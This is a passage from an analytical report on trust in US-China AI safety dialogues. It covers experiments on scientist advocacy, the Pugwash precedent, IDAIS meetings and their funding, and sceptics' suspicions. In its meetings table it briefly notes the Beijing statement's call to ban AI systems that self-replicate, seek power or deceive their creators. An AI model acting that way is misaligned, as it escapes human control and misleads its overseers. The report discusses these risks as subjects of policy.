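| Alabrese and colleagues | 1,700 Americans, then another 2,000 with the same main results | Partisan academics against neutral ones | Strong Republicans were 39 per cent less credible and strong Democrats 11 per cent less. For moderates the figures were 9 and 7 per cent. |
| Van Sebille and colleagues | 996 Dutch adults | A professor who urges readers to remove their tiles against one who gives only the facts | The advocate scored slightly higher, by at most about 0.2 of a point on a seven-point scale. |
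| Thürmer and colleagues, first study | 491 Americans | A scientist who attends rallies against one who gives public lectures | The activist seemed slightly less competent (about 0.15 standard deviations) but was no less persuasive. |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second study | 636 Americans | A scientist who commits civil disobedience against one who only teaches and does research | The activist seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and trust in the research field fell. |
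| Dablander and colleagues | 2,856 Americans | A scientist who joins a protest against one who only endorses it | There was no evidence of a loss. |

The findings in the last two rows are compatible. Thürmer and colleagues point out that the earlier protest study included no scientist who stayed out of the protest altogether, so it could not measure how getting involved affects credibility. In their own study, each participant read about an activist and a non-activist, one after the other, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than in ordinary life.

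Averages also hide disagreement between audiences. In the experiment by Alabrese and colleagues, Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning scientists about equally and rated Republican-leaning scientists lower, while Republicans tended to prefer moderately Republican scientists. Even in the Dutch study, advocacy seemed to help the professor among readers who were worried about climate change and hurt him a little among those who were not. A campaigner might accept losing trust in one group to gain it in another, but a dialogue between rival countries needs trust in both.

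Journalists, who deal with experts professionally, react in the same partisan way. Alabrese and colleagues also showed their profiles to 135 journalists from various countries, who rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones. They rated Democratic scientists 5 per cent less credible, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample contained many liberals, and its conservative journalists were biased in the opposite direction.

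### Who pays, and where the partners come from

Experiments on funding have mostly dealt with medicine and industry. In one, published by Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. Each summary named a company or the US government's National Institutes of Health as the funder, or named no funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high with company funding as with government funding. Doctors also had less confidence in company-funded trials than in those with no named funder, even when the methods were rigorous.

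Naming a suspect funder can therefore reduce trust immediately, as Eaton's name did for Pugwash. The size of the effect for drug companies does not apply to Pugwash, because a drug company profits from a favourable trial in a way that Eaton could not profit from a conference. Hardly any experiments seem to have tested how trust changes when a foundation or foreign government pays for talks between rival countries.

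These findings do not make secrecy a good answer. Zhang found the largest losses among people who had not expected the endorsement, and discovering an undisclosed donor would presumably surprise people too. Some earlier experimental evidence suggested that scientists lose trust merely by disclosing their values, but a replication did not find this effect.

Officials' reactions to foreign partners are better documented. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which American policymakers and scientists judged research proposals that were identical except that the foreign partner was based in either China or Germany. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts, unconditional support was 68 per cent for the German version and 28 per cent for the Chinese one, according to *The China Penalty Is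 Quietly Reshaping American Science*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre.

The gap of 40 percentage points measures willingness to fund, which may not reflect credibility, because an official can believe a Chinese scientist is honest and still worry about where the results will go. But this experiment is the closest of these to a dialogue, because the judges included policymakers and the partner came from a rival state. The penalty also appeared among American scientists who had already worked with colleagues in China.

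Much of the difference came from people who approved the Chinese proposal with conditions. Furnas and colleagues found a smaller shift towards outright rejection. If officials treat dialogues the same way, an organiser under suspicion should expect demands more often than a flat refusal, for instance about who attends or what they discuss. The State Department treated American Pugwash roughly this way in the 1960s, when it briefed participants but kept its own officials away.

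### What people say they want from scientists

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from a survey of 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country had low trust overall. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, followed by integrity at 3.58, good intentions at 3.55 and openness to other views at 3.33.

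Most people also wanted scientists to take part in public life, and 83 per cent agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science. Only 23 per cent disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, 21 per cent that they should be more involved in policymaking, and 19 per cent that they should communicate their findings to politicians. About a quarter chose the middle of the scale on such questions, so some of those who did not object were neutral.

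These answers do not contradict the experiments. People who approve of scientists advocating policies may be imagining policies they already support, and may react differently to a scientist who backs something else. The survey also asked about scientists in general, while a reader of a Pugwash statement is judging specific scientists who are commenting on a specific war.

Of four research goals, people gave the lowest priority to defence and military technology, and those who thought science put too much effort into it trusted scientists less. The average priority given to this goal varied widely, from 1.88 out of 5 in Uruguay to 4.07 in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A participant's background in weapons research may therefore impress officials but make parts of the public trust a dialogue less.

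Comparisons between countries need more care. Cologna and colleagues found relatively low trust in Russia and several former Soviet republics. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed the data to see whether the questions worked the same way in every country. The order of countries stayed broadly the same, but 62 of the 68 changed rank, typically by three places and in one case by fifteen. Yang and Ma could make only the measures of good intentions and openness comparable across countries. Competence and integrity, which matter most to a dialogue's credibility, were harder to compare.

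### Strangers and colleagues

In most of these studies, members of the public read a few hundred words about a scientist they had never heard of and answered questions minutes later. Zhang could not say whether the loss of trust in *Nature* lasted a week. But people in a dialogue may have known one another for years. When Topchiev wrote to his colleagues in 1960 to protest about the U-2 flight, they could consider the letter alongside everything else they knew about him, so it probably changed their opinion of him less than it would have changed a stranger's.

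Officials may also be harder to reassure than the public, because they have more to lose. A reader who trusts the wrong scientist in an online survey suffers no consequences. Johnson's advisers worried about what Congress would say if he sent Pugwash his greetings. That worry did not depend on whether they trusted the scientists, so ratings of competence or honesty would not have measured it.

Most of the experiments also took place in the United States, and their partisan comparisons were between Democrats and Republicans. A Russian or Chinese official may have different ideas about what makes a scientist independent, or may not expect independence at all.

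### How to test a dialogue directly

A better experiment would recruit officials, advisers and security specialists in two rival countries and show each several realistic invitations to unofficial talks. Researchers would randomly vary who was paying: a foundation at home, one in the rival country, both together, or an unnamed donor. They would also vary whether the organiser had recently condemned one of the governments, and whether the guest list included someone the participant already knew and trusted. Participants would say whether they would attend, and whether they would pass the conclusions on to a superior. If a trusted guest removed most of the reluctance caused by a suspect funder, the experiments on strangers would be a poor guide to dialogues.

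Real invitations would provide stronger evidence, but there are too few of them. Researchers would need about 170 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptances from 50 to 35 per cent. The organisers of the first Pugwash conference sent only 64 invitations. Several organisations would have to pool their records, or let researchers vary which true facts about their funding appeared at the top of their invitation letters.

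A historical comparison would be cheaper. Pugwash and the European Leadership Network both had Russian members when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but only Pugwash proposed recognising Crimea as Russian. Researchers could count how many people from each country accepted invitations from the two organisations, and how often officials attended, in the three years before and after the invasion. Because the war affected both organisations, a sharper fall at Pugwash among Ukrainians and their neighbours would suggest that the proposal was a cause. The comparison would not be conclusive, because the organisations differ in many other ways, but it would measure how people responded to invitations to real meetings.

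## What have organisers of AI risk dialogues learned from these cases?

In 2023, organisers began to bring American and Chinese scientists together to discuss the dangers of AI. They relied on history, handbooks and their own judgement because they had no experiments on real dialogues to guide them. On 31 October that year the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the guide in which Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule for such meetings.

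Fynn Heide, who wrote the guide with two others, was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the AI safety research group FAR.AI, he helped develop the first IDAIS meeting, which took place on the day the guide came out. Where IDAIS matches the guide, Heide may have been applying its lessons, or the guide may describe what he was already doing.

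### Where the advice comes from

Guest and colleagues considered meetings between people from at least the United States and China who would not represent their governments and would mostly have technical backgrounds. They would discuss catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

The first source of evidence was past events that brought together people from countries on bad terms to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. A non-systematic search found Pugwash, the Asilomar conference on DNA research, and a series of AI ethics workshops that began in 2019. Asilomar was a poor match on nationality, since only 12 of its 139 participants came from countries not allied to the United States, and six of those were from Switzerland. The workshops did not centre on catastrophic risks. Pugwash became the main case because it fitted best and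 had the richest literature.

The second source was two handbooks on track II diplomacy, one of them Jones's. Experienced practitioners wrote both, but the books mainly cover ending violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. The third was the authors' own knowledge of AI governance, though they admitted having little experience of AI safety dialogues.

Guest and colleagues also acknowledged that lessons from decades ago might no longer hold, and that few Chinese scientists had taken part in Pugwash. They argued that the Cold War Soviet Union may be a better guide to today's China than Cold War China is. They expected Chinese participants now to have closer ties to their government than Americans do, as Soviet scientists had. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't address why Beijing stayed away for 25 years, which is the part of the record that a dialogue with China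 most needs to explain. They thought that unofficial talks on nuclear security between American and Chinese experts might be particularly relevant, but left them out of what they called a comparatively short report.

### Which lessons Pugwash supports

Some of the advice is based on a Pugwash episode, and some on little more than the authors' reasoning. The last column of this table compares each piece of advice with the wider history.

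| Advice | Basis in the guide | Fit with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Use non-partisan funding | Eaton's money, and Jones's book | Good for Washington. In Beijing, the break with Eaton made Pugwash look more American. |
| Invite people with varied views of the other countries | Judgement | Pugwash recruited strategists such as Kissinger, but Kennedy's election makes the effect hard to isolate. |
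| Include third countries | Judgement, and writing on AI governance | Mixed. Europeans helped to bring the two Germanies together, but Pugwash's criticism of NATO plans then angered Washington. |
| Meet on neutral ground that everyone can reach | Jones's book, and visa trouble at Pugwash | Good. East Germans could attend in Yugoslavia but not in London. |
| Keep secret who said what | The Pugwash committee thought it essential | Plausible, though the committee was judging its own rule. |
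| Consider keeping some names secret | The Johnson administration's fear of political attack | Weak, because the critics attacked Pugwash as a whole. |
| Consider publishing a summary | Judgement, and Asilomar's effect on research rules | Mixed. Statements reached the public but caused many of Pugwash's quarrels with the State Department. |
| Avoid seeming to conduct foreign policy | Pugwash and track II talks as examples of people speaking for themselves | Only a precedent. Officials distrusted Pugwash despite the rule. |

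The guide defines non-partisan funders as those without strong links to a political party, or to a hawkish or dovish view of a participating country. Guest and colleagues cite Eaton as a cautionary example. They add that some people thought Pugwash too communist and others too anti-communist, and that both groups avoided its ideas. No donor could have satisfied both groups. To apply the definition, an organiser has to ask how a funder would look to each participating government.

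The case for keeping participants' names secret draws on the example of Johnson's officials, who kept their distance from Pugwash because they feared being attacked for dealing with communist stooges. Guest and colleagues argue that a public outcry against a scientist can make officials avoid that scientist, even if they knew about the meeting all along. They do not suggest hiding participants from governments, which they think is neither possible nor desirable. Johnson's officials, however, were wary of Pugwash itself, so a shorter guest list would not have reassured them.

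The guide advises facilitators to avoid the charge of unauthorised diplomacy by making clear that participants represent only themselves, and by keeping the conversation on AI rather than relations between their countries. It also suggests spending little time on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. This advice is a judgement, and IIASA's loss of American government funding suggests that avoiding military subjects offers little protection.

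### Trade-offs the guide admits

Keeping attendance secret lets cautious people come and protects the others from being associated with a controversial participant. But it also hurts the dialogue's credibility and denies participants public credit for working on safety. A summary with few names will also attract less attention. Guest and colleagues add in a footnote that inviting both hawks and doves does less for a dialogue's image if nobody knows who came. They suggest naming only the people who would gain from being named, and saying that the list is incomplete. Pugwash's organisers did not say that their count was incomplete when they left Burhop out of it in 1957.

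Including participants from third countries may stop people from treating the meeting as a contest between the United States and China, and may make it look more legitimate than a meeting of two great powers. But among the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, India was the only one besides the United States and China that was not a clear American ally. A meeting that simply invited the world's best experts would therefore place the Chinese participants among people mostly from the United States and its allies. Pugwash's committee had a similar imbalance in 1958. The organisers could add people from neutral countries or from China's allies, but Guest and colleagues warn that fewer of them might have the right expertise, which could weaken both the discussion and its influence.

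Inviting technical experts creates a separate risk, because people who understand dangerous AI systems often know how to build them. A participant might reveal an insight that helps a rival or speeds up development everywhere, and employers who fear this may not let their staff attend. Guest and colleagues think the added risk is small, since researchers can already publish what they want to share, and American and Chinese participants have good reasons to be careful with each other. They recommend clear rules against sharing technical details, and possibly excluding people who work on the most advanced systems.

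The authors also feared that talk of catastrophe could backfire. They and people they knew had repeatedly seen listeners respond to warnings about powerful AI by wanting their own group to develop it faster. Their evidence is anecdotal. The worry is specific to AI, since everyone at Pugwash already knew that hydrogen bombs were powerful.

### The IDAIS meetings

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting, two from Chinese institutions and two from North American ones. Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing had both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The others were Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The organisers describe the first four meetings on their own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Tsinghua University describes the fifth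 in *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Partner | What the statement calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | None named | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Bans on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |
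| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | International agreements for AI emergencies, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on how to verify them |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Compulsory safety testing, red lines that an international body helps to verify, and systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

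The Oxford statement also called on leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, according to the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's research centre, CHAI. It called on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

The comparison with Pugwash is part of how IDAIS presents itself. In the Beijing statement, the signatories credit scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert nuclear war, a stronger claim than the evidence on Pugwash's own influence supports. After the Venice meeting, Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likened the dialogues to Pugwash. Noema is published by the Berggruen Institute, IDAIS's partner in Venice, so the comparison was not independent.

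Most signatories are academics, but company staff have also signed, including the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research, and a researcher from Anthropic. IDAIS has not excluded people from companies that build advanced systems, though the guide leaves that option open. Since the statements mostly ask such companies to change what they do, leaving them out would have been a serious weakness.

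Some signatories have been close to governments. Two worked for Singaporean public bodies. Fu Ying, a former Chinese deputy foreign minister, signed statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists no position for her. Heide and other employees of the organising body have also signed statements, which makes it harder to see the organisers as neutral facilitators.

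### Where IDAIS follows the guide

IDAIS has met twice in England, twice in China and once in Italy, rather than in Switzerland or Singapore, the neutral places that Guest and colleagues suggested. Britain and Italy are American allies, so the meetings have alternated between the two camps, as Pugwash's later meetings did. This lets each side act as host, but it also ties each meeting to its local partner. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence as a quasi-government body funded by the Chinese state and a leading developer of advanced AI. Less than five months after their guide was published, the academy was the partner for the second IDAIS meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

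The first meeting had the imbalance among third countries that the guide predicts. Besides Chinese and Americans, the organisers mention scientists from Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe. Singaporeans joined later, but the published lists still include few people from countries in neither camp.

IDAIS's approach to confidentiality is close to the guide's compromise. IDAIS publishes the names of signatories and a short account of each meeting without attributing remarks to anyone. But *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists only signatories, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone attended and declined to sign. IDAIS also issues its statements in English and Chinese, which helps with another of the guide's concerns, that AI safety terms can have different nuances in the two languages.

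IDAIS's statements go well beyond a summary. The guide suggests that a summary might express shared concerns, propose policies and identify questions for research, whereas IDAIS has issued a consensus statement with policy demands every time. Pugwash had largely given up such comprehensive statements by 1981. IDAIS has perhaps found agreement easier because it is younger, it keeps to one subject, and nobody has to sign on behalf of a country.

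The scientists then take the statements to officials. In Beijing and Shanghai they met company executives and senior Chinese officials, whom the organisers do not name. In Venice they presented their proposals to policymakers and Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland. The organisers' accounts of these four meetings mention no comparable session with senior American officials. The simplest explanation is that IDAIS has met in China but not in the United States, though an American sceptic could still ask why the scientists seem to have better access in Beijing than in Washington.

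The timing of the Shanghai meeting raised a similar difficulty. The scientists signed their statement on the sidelines of China's World AI Conference, according to the newsletter *Special Edition*. China used the same conference to propose a new global organisation for AI cooperation. The organisers' summary of the statement calls for an international body to coordinate standards but does not mention the Chinese proposal. IDAIS therefore kept to Rabinowitch's rule of not endorsing a government's plan, though a hurried newspaper reader might have mistaken the statement for an endorsement.

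The subject in London was AI-enabled attacks, which is close to the national security topics that the guide treats with caution. The signatories handled this by focusing on non-state attackers, warning that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. The US and Chinese governments both have reason to fear such attackers, so the scientists could discuss them without taking sides.

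### Who pays for IDAIS

IDAIS began without its own legal entity. From 2023 its organising team, the Safe AI Forum, was a project of FAR.AI under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and manages a project's money. FAR.AI says the separation began in late 2024, and it announced the completion on 1 May 2025 in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The forum, which Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, is now an independent American charity, though FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity.

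The grants below, and the figures for them, come from three donors. They are the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn and others; Open Philanthropy (*Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses*); and the Packard Foundation (*SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*).

| Donor | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $500,000 | 2024 | IDAIS |
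| Jaan Tallinn | $580,000 | 2024 | The Safe AI Forum, through FAR.AI |
| Open Philanthropy | $1,167,513 in two grants | Not stated | The forum's work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation | $300,000 | 2025 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation | $150,000 | 2026 | Core support for IDAIS |

These grants total about $2.7 million, and Tallinn and Open Philanthropy provided five-sixths of that. Some of the money may have paid for the forum's other work, and the Chinese partners may have covered some costs of the meetings they hosted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no further grants to the forum in its 2025 and 2026 rounds.

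The money does fairly well on attitudes to China by the guide's own test, as none of the three donors is known mainly as a hawk or a dove. But a suspicious official in Beijing might pick out two details. Tallinn gave the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, $300,000 in the same 2024 round as the IDAIS grant. That money was for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, including those on advanced chips for China. The fund's list doesn't show whether the research favoured tighter controls. The Packard Foundation files its 2026 grant under a heading that includes "Democracy, Rights, and Governance", which is a normal label for an American foundation but an awkward one in China.

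The result on party ties is less clear. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has received most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who has spent tens of millions of dollars supporting Democratic candidates. A Republican official could reasonably hesitate over that. Tallinn's grants are harder to place politically, since they include large sums to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right.

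The test also misses two problems, one of which is the concentration of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $4 million from Tallinn in 2024 for Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, and smaller grants to FAR.AI, to IDAIS's partner in London and to the think tank that published the guide. Someone who distrusted Tallinn would find that he funds many of the organisations they might turn to for a second opinion, though this is not evidence that he has any say over the dialogues.

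The other problem is commercial interest, which did not arise with Eaton's money because he did not make nuclear weapons. The organisers state that the forum accepts no funding from corporate AI labs. This rule is stricter on this point than anything in the guide, but it does not exclude money from the labs' shareholders. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic, whose staff have signed an IDAIS statement. Tallinn and the Packard Foundation have also supported a research fund alongside Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

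### Panels that governments appoint

Governments have also set up their own expert panels. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of its advisory panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Australia nominated a research director at its national science agency (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025, updated 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and they had full control of its content.

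This arrangement gives governments a voice without letting them write the text. A government that dislikes a finding cannot easily claim that outsiders ignored its views, since its nominee was on the panel. According to the announcement, the authors are independent because they control the content. It does not mention rules about their financial interests.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has more formal rules. General Assembly resolution 79/325, adopted in August 2025, gives it forty members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest. IDAIS publishes no comparable rules on how it chooses participants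 or what they must declare, so outsiders have to trust that it is balanced, as they did with the early Pugwash.

Formal rules have not secured American support for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against the General Assembly's appointment of the panel's first members. The resolution that created the panel also set up a Global Dialogue on AI governance, and the United States sent only a working-level adviser when it met that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The consultations beforehand also showed how an official process can shift attention away from safety. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. IDAIS can keep its focus on safety because it has no member states to satisfy.

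Bengio chairs the official International AI Safety Report and also helped to found IDAIS, which is unofficial. The report summarises evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, while IDAIS has called for bans, budgets and treaties. In this respect, the report's experts, whom governments helped to choose, have followed Rabinowitch's advice about restraint more closely than the IDAIS scientists, who represent only themselves.

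## What are AI risk dialogues suspected of today, and how do organisers respond?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI systems. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media called it a "Cold War playbook". President Donald Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Lee (2026) reports all three reactions in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Amodei does not run a scientific dialogue organisation, but the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have also called for limits on AI, so their organisers could face the same accusations from Beijing and Washington.

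### What American sceptics suspect

One American fear is that talks about safety will pass useful technology to China. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains how this could happen. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to give answers that people rate highly, can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Tests of whether a system can help with cyberattacks can also help developers train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers because US export controls keep them from buying enough advanced chips.

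Even a method that only made AI more reliable might worry Washington, because China could then use AI in more of its military systems. Similarly, American officials once decided not to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan because they feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness.

RAND gives no example of a dialogue that leaked anything. It accepts that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same methods themselves, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter.

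Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, describes other objections in a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some American policymakers think Beijing has good reason to keep talking while giving up very little, because it could use the talks to look like a responsible power and to put off binding rules. They also point to weak enforcement of China's earlier promises on hacking and trade. Kimmel names none of these critics and adds that American officials may also want to talk without doing anything.

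A dialogue could also accidentally support a Chinese position. Lee explains that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A phrase about keeping AI under control can therefore refer to runaway systems or to the party's control over information. A Canadian scientist who signed a statement containing such a phrase might have only the first meaning in mind, but a Chinese official could quote it to defend censorship.

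Some people who strongly support talks are wary of a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that Chinese officials came to talks in 2024 wanting the controls lifted. He thinks Washington should reject any such deal. Scientists cannot relax chip controls themselves, but if they meet shortly before a government negotiation, a sceptic may think they are preparing a deal of this kind.

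### What Chinese sceptics suspect

In China, the main suspicion is that talk of AI safety serves to hold the country back. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI must always be under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

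Amodei's essay gave such critics more reason for suspicion. According to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), the essay presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether someone who described it that way was proposing restraint for everyone's benefit.

Beijing acknowledged the dangers of AI that same month, when the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six principal risks. Rao (2026) describes the essay in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen began with political security, Lee notes, and proposed stronger party leadership and better monitoring, not slower development.

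Chinese scholars have also objected to letting the United States set the terms. In May the research group Concordia AI collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanges on incident reporting and model testing, but said China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Chinese officials made a similar complaint about Pugwash in 1960, when three other countries held all the seats on its committee.

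The suspicion has some basis in the case of the US government, which has justified blacklists and export controls on national security grounds. Trump also said after meeting Xi in September that he still intended to outpace China. There is much less evidence that scientists who call for restraint are serving this policy. Trump has denounced their cause as a conspiracy, which he would be unlikely to do if it were his own plan for holding China back.

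Some American arguments for dialogue probably make Chinese participants more suspicious. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former US officials' view that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to an American who thinks only Beijing would gain, but a Chinese scientist could read it as a warning that the American side sees the meeting as a source of intelligence.

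### Whose view of the risks?

Sceptics in either country can also ask whether the funders and organisers of these dialogues decided beforehand which dangers matter. Kimmel's small poll gives this concern some support. He asked seven former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable, but the second group found them more urgent and was more optimistic about nearly all of them. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of a productive discussion: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software.

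Kimmel found most of the participants through his own contacts, so the poll is weak evidence about either group as a whole. The difference could also come from the officials' experience of seeing many talks with China fail.

Organisers may also choose Chinese participants who share their concerns. Lee writes that a small community of Chinese researchers and officials worries about losing control of advanced AI, but appears to have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Americans who meet only its members could overestimate how widely Beijing shares their fears.

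Criticism of particular unofficial dialogues is harder to find. The hawks Kimmel describes and Yuyuan Tantian objected mainly to talks between governments, and neither Lee nor Thorbecke reports an accusation against IDAIS or any other named dialogue. Such accusations may have been made in Chinese or in private, or the dialogues may still be too small to attract them. IDAIS has met five times, and Pugwash had met six times when Dodd's staff published their attack on it.

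### Choosing safer topics

Organisers can answer the fear of technology transfer by choosing what to discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers of joint work. Such work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper then compares four areas of research and finds two especially suitable: shared protocols, and verification methods, which would let countries check one another's AI activities.

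Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would allow more technical discussion than RAND would, as would Singer.

| | What to discuss | What to avoid or limit |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Risk management, incident reporting, red lines, and how to run a safety institute | Probably most technical cooperation |
| Bucknall and colleagues | Verification and shared protocols | Research that carries more of the four dangers |
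| Singer | How to test for extreme risks, including how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave | The prompts used to extract sensitive data, and specialist knowledge in fields such as biology |
| Sheehan | New threats, and ways to detect and reduce dangerous capabilities | Methods that add much to what a model can do |

The main disagreement is over testing. Sheehan and Singer consider it one of the most useful subjects for dialogue, while RAND warns that a test for a dangerous ability can help to create it. Sheehan accepts that the benefits and risks are hard to separate, and suggests weighing how much each method improves safety against how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. But nobody can measure safety so exactly, and the people best able to estimate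 the balance often work for companies that would gain or lose from sharing the technique.

RAND's list has the advantage that information could flow both ways. All three AI regulations that China had in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, so Americans could learn from China's experience. But RAND acknowledges that even non-technical advice could help an organisation use AI more confidently in dangerous settings.

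These proposals come from people who all had professional reasons to take cooperation seriously. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, and another, Bengio, helped to found it. Singer, who also contributed to the paper, convenes unofficial dialogues himself. The paper was not simply a defence by one organisation, however, as two of its authors were from RAND.

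### Narrow talks and safety in parallel

Narrow talks offer some protection against a wider bargain. Singer wants officials to discuss only the most extreme risks, and argues that China now takes these seriously for its own reasons. He cites Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for such risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his own company's. Kimmel suggests starting with one or two subjects on which the two governments' interests mostly align, such as terrorists' use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. In London, IDAIS similarly concentrated on non-state attackers.

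Sheehan goes further and sets aside binding agreements for now. Under what he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own systems safer because this serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two sides would meet to exchange methods and learn what the other is doing. Governments would handle the sensitive subjects, and unofficial dialogues the rest.

This approach answers several suspicions at once. If China improves safety for its own sake, it has no concession to trade for chips, and Sheehan says Washington should walk away if chips are all that Chinese officials want to discuss. Neither side has to slow down at the other's request or trust the other's promises. Sheehan thinks officials can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger, even if they cannot tell what those counterparts will do.

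Parallel efforts may not be enough, however. A company racing a foreign rival might skip an expensive test if it believes the rival has skipped it too, and a conversation cannot prove that the rival ran it. Sheehan admits that his approach could prove insufficient as the technology develops. It also falls well short of what IDAIS has asked for, including bans and international agreements. An organiser who adopted it could answer sceptics more easily, but would have to stop demanding some measures that IDAIS's scientists consider necessary.

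### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

Policy institutes have run a longer series of talks with a different design. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began a dialogue on AI in national security in 2019. The participants are specialists in security and technology, and they discuss military uses of AI directly. The 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues advised organisers to spend little time on that topic.

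Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes nine meetings held by February 2024. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, paid for them. Berggruen later became IDAIS's partner in Venice. Brookings says the teams met in neutral countries, but the ninth meeting was in Munich, and Germany is an American ally.

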